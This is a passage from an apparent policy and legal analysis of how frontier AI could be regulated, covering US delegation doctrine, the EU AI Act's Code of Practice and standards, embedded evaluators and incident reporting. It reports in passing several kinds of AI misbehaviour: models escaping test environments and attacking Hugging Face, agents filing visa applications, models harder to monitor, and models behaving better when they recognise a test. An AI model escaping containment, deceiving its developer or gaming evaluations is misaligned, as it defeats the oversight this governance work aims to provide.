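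Whether these rules apply to a nominally private AI body depends largely on who controls it. The usual test comes from *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), another Amtrak case. A corporation is part of the government if Congress created it by special law to serve public goals and the government keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit used this test to hold that the horseracing Authority's directors did not have to be appointed the way the Constitution requires for federal officers.

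The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that the *Lebron* test is the wrong way to decide who is an officer, because that depends on the power a person uses, regardless of who owns the organization. The argument is strong, because without such a rule Congress could avoid the appointment requirements by incorporating an agency as a charity. But the rule would also endanger almost every private regulator with legal powers. The line between public and private bodies is also less clear than *Lebron* suggests, since the FCC appoints the board of the nonprofit in *Consumers' Research*, and the Court still analyzed the nonprofit as a private body.

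Hassabis's proposal does not settle whether the board would be a government agency or a private body. If a cabinet secretary chose most of the board's independent experts under a statute creating the board, a court might treat it as a government agency and its members as officers. If industry chose them, the private nondelegation doctrine would apply instead. Either version could be lawful, but each would need different safeguards.

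### Three designs for an AI regulator

No court has ruled on an AI standards body, so every entry in this table is an inference from the cases above and from general law.

| Power | Industry body with no statute | Body recognized by executive order alone | Body created by Congress under an agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write rules for members | Yes | Yes | Yes, with agency approval |
| Bind companies that have not joined | No | Only through federal purchasing or existing laws | Yes, after agency approval |
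| Inspect companies | If they agree | If they agree, or as a contract condition | Probably, but doubtful in the Fifth Circuit without agency direction |
| Impose fines | By contract, within limits | By contract, within limits | Possibly, with prior agency review and a jury where required |
| Stop a release | No | No, though an agency might under existing law | The agency or a court could, on the body's advice |

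SAFA as planned would be an industry body with no statute and no government power, so the private nondelegation doctrine would not apply. Its membership contract could waive the right to a jury, but American courts generally refuse to enforce contract terms that set a payment far above any plausible loss. A fine large enough to deter OpenAI might fail for that reason. SAFA could partly avoid this problem by having members deposit money in advance, though a court might still examine the terms.

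The doctrine would apply, however, if a statute required developers to meet "SAFA's current standards", because SAFA could then change the law by revising those standards.

The stalled draft order might have produced something like a body recognized by executive order. Such an order can tell agencies how to use their existing powers, but it cannot create new duties for private companies. The Supreme Court established this in 1952, when it stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills without a law authorizing it. An order also cannot create an office with significant legal power, because the Constitution requires such offices to be "established by Law".

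Federal purchasing is the most useful existing power. An agency could refuse to buy a model that lacked a SAFA certificate, especially if officials kept the final decision. Requiring a contractor to submit every model it builds, including those the government never buys, would be much riskier legally. Several appeals courts blocked President Biden's Covid vaccine requirement for contractors' staff, partly because the purchasing statute did not clearly support such a broad condition. Federal policy also favors standards from bodies with open participation, balanced interests and an appeals process, criteria that a group of three companies would struggle to meet.

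The Commerce Department could treat a failed test as evidence when deciding whether to require an export license, but it would have to make the decision itself rather than hand it to SAFA. This arrangement would last only until a president changed the order.

If Congress created a private regulator under a federal agency and copied the SEC model, the regulator's rulemaking power would probably survive a constitutional challenge in every circuit. Its enforcement power would be more vulnerable. In most of the country, its penalties would have a good chance of surviving if they took effect only after full agency review. In the Fifth Circuit, the agency would also need control over investigations and charges before they began. That circuit matters for AI because SpaceX, which owns xAI, has its headquarters in Texas and could probably sue there.

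The safest design would have the private body draft standards, run tests and recommend action, and have the agency bring cases. The agency could still act quickly. After *Consumers' Research*, a Commerce official could read an urgent recommendation and order a halt the same day, if the statute gave the official that power. The private body would still do the expensive technical work.

### What a statute would need

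A statute that could survive even the Fifth Circuit's approach would probably contain these provisions:

- A definition of the covered developers, the harms that the rules address, and the limits of the agency's power. Courts require Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle", and California's definition of catastrophic risk would be a workable starting point.
- Agency approval before any rule takes effect, and power for the agency to rewrite or repeal rules for reasons of policy.
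- Agency power to authorize, redirect or stop an investigation or charge.
- An automatic delay of fines and suspensions until the agency has reviewed the case from scratch. Emergency halts would come from the agency or a judge.
- Collection of punitive fines through a lawsuit in federal court, where the developer could have a jury.
- A supervising official whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent and can dismiss. If the government chose most of the body's directors, a department head should appoint them and be able to dismiss them as well.
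- A fallback that lets the agency enforce the rules directly if a court strikes down the private body's powers.

Some of these precautions would be unnecessary if the Supreme Court sided with the Sixth Circuit. But a drafter in late 2026 could not know how the Court would rule, and a law that relied on the Sixth Circuit's more generous reading might spend years in court, as the horseracing law has. If the Commerce Department had to approve charges, it would also need its own investigators, so Congress could not rely on the private body instead of funding the agency.

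### What would happen to state law

Neither an industry body's membership contract nor an executive order that only states a president's policy would displace state AI laws, because only valid federal law can do that. President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws relied instead on lawsuits by the Justice Department, pressure through federal funding and a request for Congress to legislate.

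A statute could displace state law completely, set a minimum that states could exceed, or leave state law in place. The horseracing law took the first approach and replaced state rules on the subjects that the Authority covers. OpenAI also proposed the first approach in June.

Under the Supreme Court's "anticommandeering" cases, Congress may forbid states to regulate a subject but may not order states or their officials to run a federal program. The challengers in the horseracing litigation also attacked a duty on state authorities to cooperate and share information, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). If Congress wanted an AI regulator to receive California's incident reports, it would do better to offer the state money or information in return.

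States could also create private regulators. The federal doctrine limits Congress, but state constitutions have their own versions. In 1997, the Texas Supreme Court applied its state's version to strike down a private foundation that taxed cotton growers to fight the boll weevil. If California required auditors to meet SAFA's criteria, it would be legally safer for state officials to adopt those criteria themselves and keep the power to change them.

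Courts disagree about private enforcement powers. If a federal law displaced state rules immediately and a court then struck down the private body's enforcement powers, developers in that court's region might face neither state rules nor a federal body able to punish them. Congress could avoid this by displacing a state rule only while a federal standard on the same subject is in force and someone has the legal power to enforce it.

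## Codes of practice and technical standards in European law

European law also restricts the transfer of public power to private bodies. In *Meroni* (1958), the European Court of Justice ruled that a public authority could give private bodies only clearly defined tasks under its supervision, not wide discretion over policy. Since 1985 the EU has nevertheless let private organizations write much of the technical detail behind its product laws. It can do so because their standards are formally voluntary, and following one only makes it easier to prove that a product meets the law.

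The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies on a code of practice and harmonised standards. The code covers general-purpose models, including the frontier models that SAFA and Hassabis's body would test. The standards are so far meant for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps run a power grid.

### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but it leaves a code of practice to specify how much of this is enough. The AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, organized the drafting and appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups.

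Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist, and Alexander Peukert, a law professor, chaired the group on transparency and copyright. The other groups dealt with safety. Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna, chaired the group on risk assessment. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, chaired the one on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on company governance.

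Nearly 1,000 participants took part in drawing up the Code (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and collected comments on each. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, two months after the Act's deadline. The chairs decided which comments to accept. Participants had no vote, so neither industry nor anyone else could defeat a provision in a ballot, as grid companies once did at NERC. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to show compliance.

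### What the safety and security chapter demands

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk, and Anthropic's framework uses the same figure.

Under the chapter's ten commitments, a developer first writes a framework explaining how it will assess and control risks, and gives it to the AI Office. The developer must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. It then defines measurable levels of risk, decides which are acceptable, and tests the model against them. If the result is not acceptable, the developer may not proceed. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report giving its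 evidence and reasons.

Outside evaluators must normally examine the model too, unless it is no riskier than one already on the market or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer must also protect the model's weights against criminals and its own staff. It must send the AI Office an initial report within two days of learning about a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

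One commitment requires a developer to assign four responsibilities within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists them as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people who hold them must get enough staff, money, information and computing power, which most of the companies' own committees were not guaranteed. xAI's framework already named risk owners, and by signing this chapter xAI also committed to assigning the other three responsibilities.

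The Code's deadlines and list of required documents are precise enough for an outsider to check. The central decision is much harder to check, because the developer chooses the level of risk it will accept. SB 53 has the same weakness, but under the Code an official receives the developer's reasoning before release and can challenge it.

### Signing, refusing and signing in part

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026. Of the six companies behind the White House Accord, only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code.

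The Act binds every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, so signing the Code creates no new legal duties. It changes how a developer proves that it complies with the Act. The European Commission has promised to concentrate on whether signatories follow the Code, and it can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. This protection is weaker than a safe harbor, because a company that follows the Code could still breach the Act.

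A company that does not sign the Code must demonstrate compliance "through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In guidelines published with the Code, the Commission suggested that such a company compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It also warned that non-signatories might receive more requests for information. Officials may therefore still assess Meta against the Code, even though it refused to sign. The same applies to xAI on transparency and copyright.

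The signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. It is Europe's closest equivalent to a joint industry-government body for frontier AI. It deals with how to interpret the existing Code, and the Commission can act against a member without the taskforce's agreement.

### Objections to the Code

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that Meta refused to sign the Code because it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI objected mainly to the copyright chapter, which it considered an overreach. Google signed, but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets.

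Meta's objection that the Code goes beyond the Act has some merit. The Act requires developers to evaluate their most advanced models but doesn't clearly require outside evaluators, while the Code normally does. The usual reply is that signing is voluntary, which is less persuasive if officials measure everyone against the Code. Still, a company with a better method can propose it, and Meta would only have to show that its own approach meets the Act.

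Campaign groups had nearly the opposite objection. In June 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying in Brussels, was preparing a complaint about consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the groups behind the complaint accused the firms of conflicts of interest. The groups also objected that model developers had attended separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had far less access. *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* (The Brussels Times) reports that the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has a separate inquiry open into possible gaps between the Act and the Code, including on reporting energy use.

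Another objection is that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. Three research and advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several scientists raised it in an open letter, summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. This seems the most serious objection, because a report to the AI Office is useful only if someone there can tell whether it is accurate.

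### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish breaches until 2 August 2026. For models released before August 2025, it has to wait until August 2027.

The AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and order a developer to correct a fault. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the developer withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission can evaluate a model before its release (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026), but the Act does not make developers wait for such an evaluation, so it has no equivalent of the compulsory test in Hassabis's plan.

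The office appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser and has a panel of 60 independent experts. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. These channels could partly make up for its dependence on the companies' own reports.

The European Commission first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act in late August, when it sent companies requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives the date as 24 August, while *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives 29 August. One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release.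 Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission can fine companies that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, met the scientific panel to discuss the summer's break-ins, and the Commission confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In November the Commission sent them further questions about the number of incidents, the effects in the EU and the changes they had made. Uuk adds that it asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

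The Commission has also drafted procedural rules for its AI cases. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission would have five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to ten years in all. A company under investigation could see the case file only through outside advisers.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that formal proceedings were close. By then the Commission had announced no evaluation, market restriction or fine under these powers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that had urged the Commission to act early, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Four months of questions is a cautious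 start, but the Commission would find it hard to fine a company fairly without first asking what happened.

The coming cases may depend on whether the Act covers models still in testing. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. On this reading, the Commission could act against a badly sealed test only after the model had escaped. Anthropic and OpenAI would have a weaker argument against the Code, which they signed, because it asks developers to assess risks throughout a model's development.

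### How a harmonised standard gets its legal effect

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the Commission to one of Europe's recognised standards organisations. For AI, the requests went to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies that had set up a Joint Technical Committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent its first request in 2023, before the Act was final, and an amended one in 2025. The requested standards cover matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity for high-risk systems.

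Experts appointed by the national bodies draft the text. Commission officials attend as observers without a vote, and seven had registered with JTC 21 by February 2026. The draft then goes out for public comment and normally to a final vote by the national bodies. If the Commission finds that the finished standard satisfies the law, it publishes the standard's title in the EU's *Official Journal*. From that day, a product that meets the standard has a presumption of conformity, so authorities must assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

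The first AI standard to complete this process was EN 18286, on quality management. The Commission announced it on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that following the standard creates a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which requires makers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants could adopt EN 18286 and be presumed to meet Article 17, but it would get no such presumption for its training data or human oversight.

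### The missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC were originally supposed to deliver the standards by April 2025. That February, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

In autumn 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC postponed AI projects that the Commission had not requested, allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard without the final vote if the public enquiry had gone well, and asked it to move the last drafting into small groups of active experts, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). These measures probably saved months, but they also removed the national bodies' last chance to reject a text and left the final wording to fewer people.

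The delay led to a change in the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, and Virkkunen said that standards and guidelines had to come first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The amendment took effect in July 2026, and the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as toys and medical devices. The private committees had no power to postpone the rules themselves, but they gave the legislature a strong reason to do so by finishing late.

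Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards organizations refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate standards. A company that follows these specifications gets the same presumption of conformity, and one that does not must show that its own solution is at least as good. The power also covers general-purpose models. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use this power, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review.

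### Two rulings on private texts that work as law

James Elliott Construction built a youth center in Dublin using crushed stone from a supplier called Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that swells when exposed to air and moisture. The builder sued for breach of contract, and the case involved a harmonised standard for such stone. The Irish Supreme Court asked the European Court of Justice whether the European court could interpret the standard, which a private body had written.

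In *James Elliott Construction v. Irish Asphalt* (2016), the Court of Justice held that it could interpret harmonised standards. A harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference, because it then has legal effects. The Court relied on the Commission's control over the process, since the Commission requests the standard, closely monitors its development and publishes the reference. It also held that the standard did not dictate how an Irish court must decide whether the stone met the contract, so the builder could prove its case with other evidence.

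The Commission responded by revising its template for requests and its instructions to officials, and by publishing references in the legislative series of the *Official Journal* instead of the series for notices. It now checks each standard with some care, it says, "to avoid legal challenges". This probably slows approval, and it also limits how far a standard can depart from the law it supports.

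In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v. Commission* (2024), two nonprofits asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on testing coated items for nickel release. The Commission refused because CEN sells its standards and holds copyright in them. A lower EU court upheld the refusal, but the Court of Justice overturned that judgment. It held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to read the rules that determine their rights. The judgment threatens the income of standards bodies that fund their work by selling standards.

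The Court did not rule on how standards are written. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, pointed out this gap in April 2026 in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter to the Commission's president. The Ombudsman's inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, which wanted the minutes of JTC 21 and the names of its experts' employers. The Commission replied that drafts are not yet law and that releasing working papers would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. It also did not know who employed the experts, since the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed them.

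This is an odd position for an authority that must monitor the process closely. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) describes the committees as dominated by industry. The Commission cites a JTC 21 survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, but an "independent" may be a consultant with corporate clients, and outsiders cannot check. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced on 27 November 2026 that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, had asked the Commission to act.

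Together, the rulings mean that when a private text gains legal force, EU courts can interpret it and anyone can demand a copy. The same would apply to SAFA's rules if the EU ever recognized them in this way.

### ISO/IEC 42001

Many companies hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management published in December 2023. ISO and IEC, which issued it jointly, are private federations of national standards bodies. Each participating country has one vote. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Some national bodies are government agencies and others are private, as in the United States. Companies supply many of the experts to both kinds.

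The standard describes a management system in which a company must set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and the effects of its systems, audit itself and correct what it finds. ISO doesn't issue certificates itself, so the company hires a certification body, which inspects its documents and interviews its staff. The certificate usually lasts three years, and the certification body returns each year for a smaller check. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers.

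A certificate is therefore evidence that a company has procedures and follows them, but not that any particular model is safe. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, and its models still got out of their test environments in 2026. The standard might have had no bearing on those tests, and a management audit would not normally look for an open route to the internet.

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary unless a law, a contract or a customer requires it. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, offered some legal protection to companies that used the standard. The European Commission, however, examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy Article 17 of the EU AI Act and concluded that the standard and the Act had fundamentally different ideas of risk and different aims. ISO management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives, while the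 Act defines it as the likelihood and severity of harm, chiefly to people's health, safety and rights. A company could meet the ISO standard while its product harmed people, so JTC 21 had to write EN 18286 instead.

### Which tasks stay with the public authority

The EU has given up most of the writing, one of the six governing tasks. Independent experts drafted the Code and private committees draft the standards, while officials organize and observe.

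The Commission has kept a limited power of approval over standards. It can refuse to publish a standard's reference or publish it with restrictions, and it can later withdraw the reference if a member state or the European Parliament objects. It cannot change the technical content. FERC has a similar power over electricity standards.

The AI Office oversees general-purpose models, and national authorities oversee most other systems. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its maker usually checks compliance itself. The AI Act requires an independent assessment for some biometric systems, but makers can forgo it if they have followed harmonised standards, which are written by private organizations.

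Public bodies carry out the other three tasks. The Commission decides whether a developer of a general-purpose model has broken the Act and sets the fine. The developer can appeal to the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine, whereas the SEC can reduce but not increase a penalty that FINRA has imposed. CEN, CENELEC and the chairs of the Code have no part in these tasks, so the dispute over private enforcement that divides American courts hardly arises.

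The weak point is approval. Refusing a bad standard has little downside for the Commission if a better one is coming soon, but by late 2025 the law's own timetable depended on the drafters. The Commission's power to refuse then depends on how willing it is to write common specifications itself. That would take expertise that the AI Office believes it has but has not yet had to use.

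## Monitoring compliance and punishing breaches

The European Commission has to detect a breach before it can fine a developer. FINRA's examiners can often find a broker's breaches in its trading records. The comparable records for a frontier model include test logs, network settings and messages between engineers, and they stay inside the company.

How much an overseer needs to see depends on the rule. To enforce the 30-day rule, it needs little more than the dates when the testers got full access and when the model was released. A rule that developers must isolate hacking tests from the internet is much harder to enforce, because a finished model doesn't show how its developer tested it. An inspector would need the network settings and logs from the day of the test, and would probably want to talk to the engineers who set up the test.

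The overseer also needs the power to demand records that the company didn't offer, question employees without their managers present, and stop a test or a release while it investigates. Its penalties have to cost the company more than the breach saved. The EU's AI Office has most of these powers on paper. No American body has them for frontier AI, so overseers in the United States rely on tests before release, evaluators who work inside the companies, and the companies' own incident reports, all of which the companies largely control.

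### Testing before release

CAISI and the company Scale AI recently developed DualChem, a test for frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (the title uses the unit's new initials). It contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models, which got about half the answers right, and the best models got about two-thirds. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous.

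DualChem's questions are secret, as those of Hassabis's body eventually would be. The scores measure a model's chemistry knowledge and how readily it gives that knowledge to users, but not whether a novice could use the model to make a weapon, which is what officials most want to know. The partnership is also awkward because Meta, a frontier developer, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025.

CAISI works with private firms partly because it has few resources of its own. According to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), the Commerce Department hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been acting director since. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on models. Two former officials said the unit had recently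 been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead officials to soften findings that embarrass the industry, though others think it might bring the unit more money and attention.

Private testers cannot fully make up for lost government expertise. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that any collective effort on AI has to include rebuilding that expertise. Someone in government has to understand a test result well enough to act on it, even if a contractor produced it.

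Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, and tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. But ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House asked the two companies to withhold the models they launched on 22 September from the British until American authorities had tested them. Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from every organization outside the United States. Even the best-funded institute therefore depends on foreign companies, and apparently on a foreign government, for access to models.

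Better funding would not fix the main weaknesses of testing finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes three. Some of the worst risks of losing control of a model arise while a company uses it internally, long before release. Much of the danger also depends on company procedures that testers cannot see if they receive only the model, such as whether monitors cover every use of it. And a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than afterward.

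Apollo Research, a nonprofit-style evaluator, wants to work inside the laboratories, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test, still supports the conclusion.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since taken different approaches.

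Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio is also an evaluator, and Anthropic was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

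Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who doubts that METR's six-person team can audit a frontier laboratory. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, who follow procedures established over decades. He also expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with the reading that employee-level access brings. The number of evaluators probably matters as much as their level of access.

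Anthropic writes that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture fits this description poorly. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. Accenture is large enough to survive without the fee, but a harsh report could hurt a product it helps to sell. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

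METR relies on donors and reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It also disclosed two security incidents this year. Attackers stole a key to some public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A laboratory therefore has a legitimate reason, as well as a self-interested one, to control what evaluators take off its premises.

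OpenAI announced its program on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the evaluators' own announcements describe the work:

| Assessor | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
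| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment | Six weeks from early December, without pay |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the conditions. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can have intellectual property and other non-public information removed from the report. The full version goes to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which also hears disputes. Giving the committee the full report may be the most useful term, since the committee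 has no known staff of its own and otherwise learns about the company mostly from management.

A much less helpful term bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. One of the two models behind the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased, and the public could learn about such a model only if OpenAI chose to disclose it. Transluce also writes that its access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's.

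Conversations with staff are also restricted. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they talk in any depth. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

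*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms from Apollo. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI may not demand that a finding be cut simply because it is unfavorable. Mowshowitz thinks the four groups are good choices and credits OpenAI for inviting them without being forced to. He also concludes that the program falls short of Altman's pledge, and notes that OpenAI presented it as meeting the Accord without mentioning the pledge.

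Employees' willingness to talk matters as much as the formal terms. In October OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators will learn less from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

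SB 53 protects safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within their own company. It does not cover reports to private evaluators, so a law that relied on embedded evaluators would need to add that protection.

### Incident reports

A company's own reports can reveal problems that no tester thought to look for. Much of what the public knows about the problems of 2026 comes from these reports, including the visa applications that Anthropic's agents filed between May and August, which became public in October.

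SB 53 already requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
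- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it could qualify only as the last kind, and OpenAI could dispute that. The law is meant to give early warning, but it would probably have missed this incident, the clearest warning of the year. The EU's code of practice is better on this point because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches whether or not anyone is hurt.

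Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force is considering a federal requirement to report incidents. According to MeriTalk, he wants a timely and comprehensive process that also settles how companies and officials respond, and he cited the visa applications as a reason to make reporting mandatory. He has not said which incidents would count. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says there are 80 known incidents at OpenAI. If every attempt to leave a test environment required a report, officials would need enough staff to sort the alarming cases from the trivial ones.

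A board would also have to decide whether an incident report can lead to punishment. If it can, companies will interpret the definition of an incident as narrowly as they legally can. Aviation partly separates reporting from punishment. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for a pilot who reports an unintentional mistake to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or deliberate violations.

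An AI version could punish concealment heavily and forgive careless mistakes that a company reports promptly. Officials would give up some deserved fines, but they cannot punish an incident they never hear about, and the victims may not notice it either.

### Laws that rely on auditors

SB 53 does not require an auditor to check whether a company's reports are complete. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses outside assessors and disclose how far they were involved in assessing a new model, so a company that used none would only have to say so. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. It also recommends that California strengthen the field of independent assessors, and lists how to sort incident reports among the questions the state has to settle.

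Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028. California's AB 1405, which established the state's register of AI auditors, regulates the auditors themselves. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let California's attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. The bill would have encouraged certification, rather than requiring it, by giving developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits over injuries.

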